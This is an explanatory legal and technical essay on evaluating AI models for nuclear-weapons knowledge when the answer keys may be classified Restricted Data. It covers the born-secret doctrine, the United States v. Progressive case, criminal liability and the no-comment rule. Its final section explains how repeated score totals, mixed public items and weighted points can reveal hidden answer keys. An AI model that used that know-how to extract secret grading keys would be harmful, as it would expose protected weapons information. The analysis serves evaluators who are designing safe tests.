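# Grading AI outputs when the correct answers are classified under the US Atomic Energy Act

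## Restricted Data and what it means to grade an AI model

Restricted Data is information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies. AI developers and governments want to know whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the direct way to find out is to ask the model technical questions and grade its answers. The grader has to know the right answer, which may be Restricted Data. Only people with a government clearance are allowed to see it, and they are not free to tell others whether the model got it right.

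### What the Act covers

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies them or removes them under section 142 of the Act. Because the definition does not specify who must produce the data, how far it covers private and machine-written text is legally unsettled.

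The Department of Energy's rules for applying the Act are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The online edition, the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, repeats the definition of Restricted Data and adds the procedure for applying it. Most of the current wording comes from a rewrite by the Department of Energy (2018), which describes the Act as giving the department government-wide authority over Restricted Data. No other agency may decide for itself that new information is Restricted Data.

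Most American secrets come about in another way. Ordinary classified information, officially National Security Information, is classified because an official acting under Executive Order 13526 has determined that it needs protection. Until an official makes that decision, the information is unclassified. With Restricted Data the starting point is the reverse. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret": the information is classified from the moment it exists. (Part 1045 is not perfectly tidy on the point. Its general definition of classified information speaks of information "determined to be" Restricted Data, which on its own would suggest that a decision has to come first. The presumption about new information is the more specific provision, though,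 and anyone planning a test would be unwise to bet against it.)

Unlike National Security Information, which can carry a date for automatic declassification, Restricted Data stays classified until an authorised person declassifies it. A leak does not declassify it, although the department will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

Part 1045 also covers two related categories. Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It is information, mostly about the military use of weapons, that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly agreed to protect like ordinary secrets. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programmes and is used for intelligence work. A test with questions on weapon deployments or a foreign programme could involve information in either category.

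### Levels and clearances

Restricted Data is a category, and it says what sort of information a document holds. The level is a separate label for how much harm disclosure would do. There are three levels:

- Top Secret, for information vital to national security whose unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage";
- Secret, where the expected damage is "serious";
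- Confidential, where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

For each level, an official must be able to identify or describe the harm. The marking SECRET//RD on a page gives both the level (Secret) and the category (Restricted Data). The document's front page also carries a warning that unauthorised disclosure can bring administrative and criminal sanctions.

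Access to Restricted Data requires a background investigation and a need to know the particular information for one's work. At the Department of Energy, the usual authorisation is a Q clearance, which covers Restricted Data at all three classification levels, while the lower L clearance covers it only at the Confidential level. The Defense Department gives its own people access under its own clearances. Before anyone gets access, Part 1045 also requires training in what may be Restricted Data, who must review documents that might contain it, and how to challenge a classification that seems wrong.

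A clearance lets its holder read classified information but not decide what is classified. For individual documents, a trained derivative classifier makes that decision by comparing the document with official classification guides, and only in subjects where he or she has working expertise. The classifier is called "derivative" because he or she only applies decisions that the department has already made. If no guide covers the information, the classifier cannot rely on his or her own judgment, however expert, and the question goes to the Director.

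### How the department rules on new information

The Director's ruling, which Part 1045 calls an initial determination, rests on two conditions. The information must fall within the statutory definition, and its unauthorised release must reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The definition is very wide, since much of what engineers know about nuclear power stations concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. The second condition therefore does much to limit what counts as Restricted Data.

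The Director first checks that nobody is using classification for a forbidden purpose: to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public and worker health and safety. The Director then considers the presumptions in section 1045.80, which list six areas where information is generally Restricted Data and fourteen where it is generally unclassified. Most of the areas on the two lists can be paired by subject.

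| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Generic weapon effects; the fact that weapons use certain safety features | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, for retired weapons as well as current ones |
| Materials | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are mainly useful for weapons work |
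| Production of nuclear material | General descriptions of processes and their theory of operation | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology | Features of military reactors, above all naval ones, that civilian power reactors do not need or share |
| Tests and stockpile | Time, place and yield range of US tests; total inventories that reveal nothing about the stockpile | Specific deployments, yields and capabilities; vulnerabilities of US weapons |

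The remaining unclassified areas are basic science and engineering, magnetic confinement fusion, uranium and thorium as ores and raw materials, fuel reprocessing technology (if it does not reveal classified production rates or inventories), the types of waste that weapons work produces, health and environmental information, and the mere presence of a material at a named department site.

In the table, the line between classified and unclassified information usually runs within a subject, and it depends mostly on the amount of detail or the physical conditions. This is awkward for a test because a question may ask for a general description, which is presumed unclassified, and a model that answers thoroughly may include details that are not.

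These presumptions hold "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", and Part 1045 treats them as a starting point for argument. Outsiders have little way to see where the Department of Energy departs from them. The 1997 rules required the department to justify exceptions and produce an annual report. It dropped both duties in 2018, reasoning that the presumptions were only a starting point and that it had received a single request for the report in two decades. An uncleared test writer who relies on the list of unclassified areas is probably safe in basic chemistry but much less so near the middle of the table.

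After the presumptions, the Director weighs seven criteria. One is whether the information is so widely known, or so readily apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the classification system look foolish. Four concern harm: whether publication would help others develop countermeasures to US weapons or otherwise jeopardise those weapons, significantly help adversaries gain a nuclear capability, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. The last two concern the benefits of publication to public welfare (including public discussion, education and economic growth) and to the running of government programmes. Part 1045 assigns no weights to the criteria, so two careful people could apply them to the same fact and disagree.

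For that situation there is a tie-breaker. If the analysis leaves "significant doubt about the need to classify", the Director cannot classify.

The doubt rule applies only to the Director when making the decision. For everyone else, new information within the definition counts as classified until the Director decides, so a grader who doubts that an unfamiliar answer is sensitive cannot use the rule to treat it as unclassified. The decision is also slow by the standards of software testing, since an AI model can produce thousands of outputs in an afternoon. When a document reaches the Director because no guide applies, the Director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance already settles the matter, and 90 days from receipt to report the result of an initial determination.

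### Whether the rules changed in 2026

In July 2026 the online Code flagged Part 1045 as recently changed, although its wording was the same. The flag probably reflects the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule of 29 May that would have added expiry dates to 28 parts of the department's regulations, in response to an executive order on energy deregulation. It would have changed Part 1045 only by adding a section, 1045.226, under which the whole part would lapse on 13 July 2031 unless the department extended it. The department gave most of the other parts one year, but gave Part 1045 five because it is among the rules that protect classified information, personnel and facilities.

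That section never took effect. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before its effective date, after receiving critical public comments. The eCFR's table of contents for 13 July still ends at section 1045.225, and the definitions in its 6 August copy are identical to those in the July text. The latest amendment listed in the part's notes dates from November 2023. Foley & Lardner also note that an identical proposal was still pending in July, with no timetable, so a sunset date may still be added. Such a date would not change the definition, the presumptions or the criteria while the part remained in force.

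### How an ordinary test works

A graded test of an AI model consists of items, each a single question or task. The output is what the model writes in response to an item. The answer key records the correct answer, or what a correct answer must contain. A grader compares the output with the key and gives a grade, and the grades for all the items add up to a score.

Suppose a chemist writes a school test question in which students must find the concentration, in moles per litre, of a solution made by dissolving 5.85 grams of table salt in water and making it up to 500 millilitres. A mole of salt weighs 58.44 grams, so the solution contains about 0.100 moles, and dividing by 0.500 litres gives 0.20 moles per litre. The chemist puts that figure in the answer key and allots two points, one for converting to moles and one for dividing by volume.

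The tester gives the item to the model several times, since its answers may differ between runs. One output completes both steps and reaches 0.20, so the grader gives it two points. Another converts correctly but stops at 0.10, without accounting for the half-litre volume, and earns one point. A third explains fluently why salt dissolves but contains no figure, and earns nothing. A grader needs the key because a reader who knows no chemistry may find the third output the most impressive.

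Suppose a test has 40 items worth two points each. A model that answers each item once and earns 62 of the 80 points scores 77.5 per cent. The grader can be a chemist, a short program that checks the number, or an autograder, which is an AI model used to grade another model's outputs. Open-ended tasks, such as planning an experiment or finding the fault in one, may have no single correct answer. The answer key is then a rubric, a list of points that a good answer has to make, and somebody has to write that knowledge down in full before grading can start.

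A careful tester also checks the grading. A second chemist grades a sample of the outputs without seeing the first chemist's grades, and the two discuss any differences. If the answer key looks wrong, they check it against a handbook. The tester can then publish the test items, some outputs and the scoring method so that another laboratory can repeat the test or point out a mistake.

### What the law takes away

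The chemistry test depends on four conditions that usually go unstated because they hold without effort: the answer is known, the grader is allowed to know it, the tester may record the result anywhere convenient, and the tester may show anyone how the result was reached. Each condition needs to be re-examined when the answer is Restricted Data.

**A known answer** may still exist. The Act restricts access to information, and cleared specialists may know what a correct output would say. But an uncleared tester cannot look the answer up and often cannot find out whether anyone has established it.

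The law most plainly limits **who may grade**. Even an excellent physicist has no lawful access to the answer key without a clearance. Graders must have the right clearance and a need to know, and the tester still has to find someone among them with the relevant expertise, since a clearance certifies trustworthiness rather than skill.

Graders also lose the **freedom to record the result**, at least on ordinary computers. Part 1045 applies to "matter", which includes paper, email and electronic data in any form, and it requires people to protect anything that potentially contains Restricted Data even before a derivative classifier has reviewed it. A rubric for such an item would concisely state the classified answer. A grader cannot lawfully enter a score like the chemist's "2 out of 2" in a spreadsheet on an office laptop if the score, read beside the output, discloses Restricted Data.

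Graders lose the **freedom to show others how the result was reached** in public, but keep some of it among cleared colleagues, who can still check one another's grades on an approved system. The department must review anything that might contain Restricted Data before release, and the no-comment rule bars people with access from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. As a result, an outside laboratory cannot repeat the grading as it could repeat the chemistry test.

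Whether the conditions are lost depends on the individual question. The salt question still meets all four, and so would many questions about reactor physics or radiation safety, even in a test meant to measure nuclear risk. Items near the middle of the table are harder to judge, because an uncleared tester may be unable to tell whether a full answer would be classified and has no access to the guides that would settle it.

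## Whether a model's answer can be classified when nobody in government wrote it

Under the Atomic Energy Act, an AI model's answer to a tester's question may be classified from the moment it is produced, even if the company trained the model on public text and no official has seen the answer. The statute's wording supports this view, but the regulations qualify it, and no appeal court has ruled on it.

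### The case for automatic classification

The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on its three subjects and makes no exception for private authors. Most of Part 1045, in the eCFR text, applies to any person or agency that generates information with the potential to be Restricted Data. The definition of "person" lists individuals, companies and institutions but not AI models, so the duties presumably fall on the company that runs the model or the tester who prompts it. Part 1045 also defines information as facts, data or knowledge, separate from the medium that contains them, so it is hard to argue that a sentence falls outside the Act because software produced it. New information within the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until somebody rules on it, so model output that fits the definition would be classified as soon as it appears.

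Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the original Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first US statute to set up a programme restricting the spread of information, and its 1954 successor as the only other one. Government lawyers later justified the restriction in briefs quoted in James Goodale's New York Law Journal column *'Born Classified'* (1979). They argued that Congress had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly, and that it wanted information "classified at birth" so that nobody could divulge it before the government had assessed it. That reasoning fits AI outputs fairly well, since the government has not assessed them either.

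The Department of Energy has been more cautious about its own "born classified" doctrine. In *Information Classification* (1997), which proposed the rules that preceded the current ones, the department said the doctrine had been effectively true when Congress wrote the Act. Nearly fifty years of declassification had since reduced Restricted Data to a core, mostly about weapons design and the acquisition of weapons or nuclear material. Under the proposal, officials would judge new information by set criteria. The department said this change "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the doctrine, because only an amendment to the Act could do that.

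### The Secretary's signature

The case against automatic classification rests mainly on section 1045.90, under which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. Either official must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision publicly in the Federal Register, but need not give any details. According to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), a report in Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood's newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists, the department adopted these limits after public interest groups criticised the whole idea of private Restricted Data.

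The first notice of this kind concerned SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Federal Register (2001) for 26 June records that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the process since 1992 and that USEC, Inc. had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. The Secretary had classified "certain elements" of it, which the notice does not identify. Secrecy News quoted an official who called the classification process "non-adversarial". The owners did not contest the decision, so no court examined it.

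Two heads of the department's classification office, one serving and one retired, recalled cases besides SILEX in which the government classified private work. These included at least one other laser enrichment technology and some laser fusion work by a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. SILEX is sometimes described as the only case, a mistake Secrecy News made and corrected after speaking to the two officials. The serving director also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, told "any person" working on isotope separation to report when a process had been demonstrated. Officials have used the power to classify private work mostly with companies that were willing to cooperate.

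It is unclear how section 1045.90 fits with the presumption about new information. On one reading, private information is unclassified until the Secretary signs. On the other, it is provisionally classified from its creation, and the Secretary's signature settles its status. The earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), allowed the Department of Energy to "classify RD which is privately generated", as if the information were already Restricted Data. The present wording refers to classifying "information" as Restricted Data, which fits the first reading better. But the department explained in 2018 that it had reworded the section only for clarity, so the change is weak evidence for that reading. The second reading seems safer, because the definition is in the statute and a regulation cannot narrow it.

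Section 1045.90 protects only information generated without a government contract. If a company tests its model under a contract with the NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, the outputs may not count as privately generated.

### Old secrets, new ones and wrong answers

Suppose a statute classified all data on casting church bells, and a government foundry kept its ratio of copper to tin secret. A model might give the foundry's ratio, an untried ratio that makes a better bell, or a ratio that makes the bell crack the first time it is struck.

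The foundry's ratio was already secret, and the model has reproduced it. A derivative classifier can compare the output with the official guide and mark it without a ruling from the Secretary, because the information isn't new. The better ratio is new, so if a private company's model produced it, section 1045.90 would apply and the Secretary would make the decision. Secrecy News makes the same distinction between "qualitatively new inventions" such as SILEX and disputes over information that the government had already generated and classified.

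Because of this line, section 1045.90 offers little reassurance for graded tests. A cleared grader can check an output against an answer key only if somebody in government already knows the answer, so an output that earns full marks on a classified item will nearly always restate an existing secret. More generally, the Department of Energy expected in 1997 that most new information in such a mature field would add detail in areas where guidance already existed.

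Under the eCFR text, the Director of the Office of Classification may classify a new finding even in an area that the department has already declassified, unless the finding is widely disseminated in the open literature. In 1997 the department gave the example of a major breakthrough in reprocessing reactor fuel.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer is Restricted Data. The definition covers "all data concerning" weapons design and does not require accuracy, so it could include false data. But a false statement is neither a fact nor knowledge, and new information can be classified only if its release would cause undue risk. It is hard to see how a design value that would make a weapon fail could help anyone build one. A wholly wrong answer is therefore probably not Restricted Data. This is of little use to an uncleared tester, who cannot tell which answers are wholly wrong. Long outputs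 are also rarely wrong in every sentence.

### United States v. Progressive

Only one court has ruled on the doctrine, in a 1979 case about a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for The Progressive, a small political monthly in Wisconsin. He said everything in it came from unclassified sources. On 27 February the department received a copy from the managing editor, Samuel Day, with a letter asking it to check the article's technical accuracy.

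The trial judge, Robert Warren (1979), set out the facts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* The department's Director of Classification and an assistant secretary read the article and decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data at the Secret level. The department's general counsel told the editors by telephone on 1 March. The next day the assistant secretary met them and offered to help rewrite the classified portions so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Warren issued a temporary restraining order the following day.

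The government conceded that some of the information was public. But it argued that facts scattered through public sources can become secret when somebody combines them, and that the article also had a core that nobody had published before. It added that the material would be Restricted Data even if it was Morland's original work. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same information and that other countries had it or could get it.

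Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a thermonuclear war. He offered the parties mediation by a panel of five people with security clearances and, when mediation failed, granted a preliminary injunction barring publication until the full trial.

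By suing, the government also answered Day's question about whether the article was accurate. An official who had written back to confirm its accuracy would have given the secret away. But to win an injunction, the government had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, and Warren wrote in his published findings that it was "more comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature. Anyone who later came across the text would know that a federal court had vouched for its accuracy.

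The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that when the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, his opinion was classified and the defendants were not allowed to read it. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources for the information. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, put his own account in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, which one newspaper published and several others threatened to publish.

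According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the injunction, declare the case moot and keep some of the court papers secret permanently. The magazine resisted because it wanted a ruling, but it did not get one. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, dated 1 October 1979, consists of the word "dismissed". The article appeared in November.

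One favourable decision supports the born-secret doctrine, and it came from a trial court at a preliminary stage. Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, and he concluded that publication "would likely" violate the Act. Other courts may find his reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### The student's bomb design

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, is often mentioned alongside Morland. In the 1970s he designed a bomb on paper from public information to argue that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson state in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

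The claim that the department classified Phillips's thesis needs more support. Goodale, writing only a few years after the event, argued that on the government's theory it "could have" enjoined publication of the thesis, which is odd wording if the department had already classified it. The two officials who listed earlier cases for Secrecy News did not mention Phillips, though they were speaking from memory. The accounts also disagree on the date, which Zhang and Henderson give as 1976 and Goodale as the spring before his column. The case is good evidence that a student could assemble a plausible design from open sources, but we can't infer much from it about how the government responds.

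### Outputs and open weights

Zhang and Henderson apply the Progressive case to AI models. They argue that a model whose output contains instructions for building a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that there is "a high chance" of liability even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs.

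Their more original argument concerns weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers (a closed model) or publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Zhang and Henderson suggest that if open weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the weights, or at least the part that holds the information, may themselves be born secret. With a closed model, the developer can filter the outputs, so perhaps only the outputs are born secret.

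The regulations support the first half of this argument more strongly than its proponents claim. The eCFR defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of model weights contains no readable sentences, but it may reveal classified information when someone runs the model.

The contrast between open and closed models is weaker. That definition doesn't depend on whether a filter keeps the information from the public, just as a secret document is still secret when it is locked in a safe. If retrievable information makes open weights classified, it should make closed weights classified too, and the company's data centre would be holding classified matter on an unapproved system. The two cases differ in how they disclose information. Publishing weights gives everyone whatever they contain and cannot be undone, whereas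 a closed model releases one output at a time.

Recalling an answer is also different from deriving it. If a model has memorised a leaked passage, it is fair to say its weights contain that passage. But a model may instead reach the same conclusion by reasoning from textbook physics. A physics textbook does not become Restricted Data because a clever reader could work out something secret from it, and it is not clear why weights should be different. No court has considered the point, and a tester who sees only the output usually cannot tell whether the model recalled the answer or derived it.

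### Who could be prosecuted

An output can be classified even if nobody has committed a crime. Sections 224 to 227 of the Act create separate offences, which require different states of mind.

| Section | Who | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Anyone with possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data, lawfully or not | Communicating it, or attempting or conspiring to | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage |
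| 224(b) | The same | The same | Reason to believe that the data will be used in that way |
| 225 | Anyone | Acquiring it, or attempting or conspiring to | Intent, as in 224(a) |
| 226 | Anyone | Removing, concealing, altering or destroying certain records that contain it | Intent, as in 224(a) |
| 227 | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and the staff of those contractors and licensees; also anyone who conspires to communicate or receive it | Knowingly communicating it to an unauthorised person | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised |

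The maximum sentence is life imprisonment under section 224(a) and ten years under section 224(b), while a breach of section 227 carries only a fine. Zhang and Henderson summarise the law as punishing anyone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data either with intent to injure or with reason to believe that injury will follow. This summary is too broad for receiving and tampering, since sections 225 and 226 both require intent. A tester who asks a model a question in good faith and gets back a classified answer has not committed the offence of receiving or of tampering.

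Communication is harder to assess. The model cannot be prosecuted because it is not a person, so a court would have to decide whether the developer "communicates" whatever its model writes for a user, including things nobody at the company knew it could write. *Progressive* does not help here, because Morland and his editors had read the article.

The other uncertainty is what counts as "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren more or less assumed this requirement was met once he had found the article dangerous. They argue that a court could treat developers the same way, especially those that have publicly warned about the nuclear risks of their own models. Their reading of the opinion is fair, but they make too much of general warnings. The department's general counsel had told the editors by telephone that this particular article contained Restricted Data and that printing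 it would injure the United States. A company that has announced that future models may pose nuclear risks knows far less about any one output.

Section 224(b) is also worded more strictly than the comparable clause of the Espionage Act. It refers to data that "will be utilized" to injure the country, whereas the Espionage Act clause, as Goodale quotes it, refers to information that "could be used" that way. Warren asked whether publication "would injure" the United States, which is not quite the statutory question, and a higher court might read the section more strictly than he did.

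People who run tests should read Section 227 most closely. It does not require intent to harm, so a cleared grader can violate it by telling an uncleared colleague the right answer just to be helpful. It also covers contractors of any federal agency and their employees, which appears to include the staff of an AI company that sells its models to the government, whether or not they hold clearances.

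### Free speech objections

Three days before Warren heard the case, Goodale made two objections to the doctrine. One was that the Atomic Energy Act punishes a person who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, over a leaked history of the Vietnam War, the trial judge had held that similar words in the Espionage Act did not cover newspapers. Warren disagreed and read the Atomic Energy Act's verbs to include publication in a magazine.

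The other objection was that every invention combines facts that are already public. If combining them is enough to create a secret, the government owns any new idea about atomic energy as soon as somebody has it. This objection applies more strongly to language models, which do little besides combine what they have read. Warren answered that the danger of this particular combination outweighed the principle, but he did not say at what point the principle would apply again.

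American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart would have allowed one only where disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Warren thought disclosures about the hydrogen bomb met that standard. A paragraph of reactor chemistry probably would not, although it might fall within the same statutory definition.

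Mark and Scher (2025) extend the argument to AI in *Governing AI R&D*, concluding that the First Amendment likely protects text generated by a language model but not the model's weights. If they are right, the government could more easily defend a ban on publishing weights than a ban on publishing generated text. They still regard restrictions on releasing open models or offering access to a model as prior restraints, and they treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Export control law raises a similar difficulty. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that current models can probably generate controlled technical data on defence equipment, although the government designed the rules for discrete transfers.

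These objections are of limited use to an evaluator, because they protect people who want to publish, and a sensible evaluator does not want to publish a working answer to a question about weapons. They would matter more to an evaluator who wants to publish the test's results, or to a developer that the government has told not to release a model.

### What to assume in the meantime

Official guidance does not yet address these issues. As of July 2026, the definitions in Part 1045 mentioned neither AI models nor weights. When the Department of Energy rewrote the rules in 2018, it said that very few private entities had access to Restricted Data, mainly holders of access permits and companies working on isotope separation. Zhang and Henderson ask the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure, noting that private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories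 but not for smaller ones.

Until that happens, a careful evaluator should assume that a correct and specific answer on a classified subject is Restricted Data, whoever or whatever wrote it. This applies even if the model learned only from public sources, since Morland made the same argument and lost. An answer that restates an existing secret also doesn't need the Secretary's signature to be classified. An output that might be such an answer therefore needs protection before anyone has settled its status.

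An uncleared tester who asks questions in good faith and keeps the outputs private probably faces little criminal risk. The risk rises if the tester shares an output after an official has warned that it is classified. It rises sooner for cleared people and federal contractors, because of section 227.

For weights, the practical assumption can be milder. If ordinary weights were classified whenever a model could produce a classified sentence, several companies might already be breaking the rules every day, and the government has not acted as though it believes that. But an evaluator should treat weights that somebody has trained further on suspected Restricted Data as containing it. The hardest case is an open-weight developer that learns from a cleared test that its model reproduces real secrets. If it publishes the weights anyway, it is in much the same position as the editors of The Progressive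 after the general counsel's telephone call. A developer that never ran the test would be in a safer legal position, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to test.

An evaluator can also write to the Director of the Office of Classification, since section 1045.15 lets anyone ask about the department's classification policies. The Director aims to reply within 60 days, and the rule forbids retribution against people who ask. The letter should describe the kind of test and the kind of question in general terms, without enclosing an output and asking whether it is correct.

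## Why a grade can reveal the secret

A grade is a judgment about technical accuracy. People with access to Restricted Data must not give outsiders such a judgment about suspected secrets, even if the text is already public and the judgment is only the word "right".

### The no-comment rule

Under section 1045.65 of the Department of Energy's regulations, as published in the eCFR, people with access to Restricted Data who find actual or possible Restricted Data in the open literature must not "confirm or expand upon" its accuracy or its classification. The section's stated reason is that a comment can do greater damage by confirming where the information is, that it is classified, or that it is correct. A leaked fact on the internet is mixed in with rumours and mistakes, and most readers cannot pick it out until someone who knows the subject identifies it.

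The rule's wording in the 2013 Code of Federal Regulations applied to "classified information in the public domain". When the Department of Energy rewrote the rule in 2018, it changed "public domain" to "open literature" and added the explanation. The current text also covers information that someone only suspects is Restricted Data, so a cleared grader who is unsure whether an answer is secret has to stay quiet too.

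The fullest interpretation is the Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), written for the department's cleared employees and contractors. It predates the rewrite, but the department's *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports* page still lists it. The bulletin defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorised person locate classified information or confirm its classified nature or accuracy. An employee can therefore comment without saying anything. For example, an employee may collect public articles about centrifuges, but may not collect only the articles that contain classified information. If an employee marks a classified passage in a public article as accurate, even with a tick in the margin, the annotated copy can become a classified document, so a derivative classifier has to review it and mark it accordingly.

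A training briefing by the Department of Energy (2014) is more relevant to grading. The department explains in it that accuracy includes whether something will or will not work. One of its examples of an improper comment is a joke that terrorists ought to read a certain article because the design in it is so bad, so calling an answer wrong is as much a comment on its accuracy as calling it right.

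The bulletin allows cleared employees to discuss information that they know to be unclassified, and it allows the department to tell the person who submitted a document for review the result. It has no similar exception for commenting on accuracy. The department can officially confirm public information when safety, health or other concerns require it, but an individual grader cannot.

It is less clear whether an unpublished output counts as open literature, which Part 1045 does not define. The bulletin limits the term to publicly available material, which would exclude the log of a private test. The briefing defines it as information outside the federal government, which would include the log. The difference probably matters little in practice, because telling an uncleared colleague that a classified answer is right may well communicate Restricted Data in itself, and section 227 of the Act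 applies whether or not anyone has published the answer.

### The deadlock

Under the imaginary law that makes all data on casting church bells secret, the government foundry's secret might be the percentage of tin in its metal. An uncleared tester asks a model for the percentage and gets "22". She has no answer key, so she cannot grade it. She shows it to a cleared bell-founder, who knows whether it is right but is not allowed to tell her. If he says yes, he has given her the secret, and if he says no, he has ruled out a value. If he grades all her other outputs but declines to grade this one, she can guess why.

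The deadlock arises only when someone without a clearance has to see a grade. In practice, that includes most of an AI company's staff and nearly everyone who reads its safety reports.

It may seem odd to protect the grade when the model has already given the answer. But models also give wrong answers, and they give them just as fluently. A model that answers the same question 20 times may name several different percentages, and a person who wants to cast a bell would have to try them all. A grade saves that work. (The judge in the *Progressive* case did the magazine's readers the same favour when he vouched for the article's accuracy in a published opinion.)

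### Measuring what a grade gives away

Information theory measures disclosure in bits. A person learns one bit from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. More generally, learning that something with probability p is true yields log2(1/p) bits, so less likely facts carry more bits.

Suppose everybody knows that the percentage of tin is a whole number from 16 to 35, which leaves 20 candidates. The tester submits the claim "more than 25 per cent" for grading, and either grade leaves ten candidates. If each further claim splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, the next grade leaves five, and later ones leave at most three, two and one, so five grades are always enough to find the percentage. If the founder grades only exact values, the tester may need as many as 19 grades, which a patient tester with a fast model can also manage.

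Suppose the secret is one of a thousand equally likely values, such as percentages stated to one decimal place. A "yes" to one specific value carries log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, and identifies the secret. A "no" carries about 0.001 bits, because it removes one candidate in a thousand. Because "no" is much more common, the average grade on a blind guess carries only about 0.01 bits, and no yes/no grade can carry more than 1 bit on average. But the average is a poor measure of the danger, because nearly all the damage comes from the rare "yes".

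A good model makes this worse, though the number of bits in the grade alone doesn't show it. If the model is right half the time, a "yes" carries only 1 bit, but the reader still ends up knowing the same secret. The output had already raised the odds of identifying the right answer from one in a thousand to one in two, which is worth about 9 bits, and the grade supplied the last bit.

How much a whole test discloses depends mostly on how the tester reports the results. For a test of 87 items, each graded right or wrong, the limits are as follows.

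| What the tester reports | Possible reports | Most it can carry on average |
|---|---|---|
| A grade for every item | 2^87 | 87 bits |
| One total | 88 (from 0 to 87) | log2(88), about 6.5 bits |
| One of four bands | 4 | 2 bits |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |

A total usually carries less information than its limit, because middling totals are more likely than extreme ones. If the model has an even chance of getting each item right, the average is about 4.3 bits. But a total of 87 out of 87 confirms every output, and with a total of 86, anyone who has the outputs can be almost 99 per cent sure that each one is correct.

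### How repeated totals expose single items

A total of 52 doesn't show which 52 outputs were right, but a tester can check any one of them by changing it and resubmitting. Suppose the tester changes the answer to item 14 from 20 per cent tin to 22 and leaves the other 86 answers alone. If the total rises to 53, the foundry uses 22 per cent. If it falls to 51, the foundry uses 20. If it stays at 52, both values are wrong. If all 87 items were true/false, the starting total and 86 such changes would reveal the whole answer key.

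Totals can reveal the grades for individual items even when nobody is attacking the test. A developer that submits each new version of its model, with small changes between versions, produces a series of totals similar to an attacker's. An evaluator who drops one disputed item and publishes a corrected total reveals that item's grade. A subtotal for a topic with only two items reveals both grades if it is zero or two.

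Mixing in items with public answers causes a related problem. If 80 of the 87 items come from textbooks, anyone who has the outputs can grade those 80 and subtract their score from the total to get the score on the seven secret items. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) describes an earlier simulation of a similar attack. The attacker knew 90 of 100 hidden answers and used a published curve of the classifier's performance to recover the other ten with high accuracy.

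Unequal points can reveal even more. If four items are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, the total reveals the grade on every item. A total of 11, for example, can only mean that the model got the first, second and fourth right.

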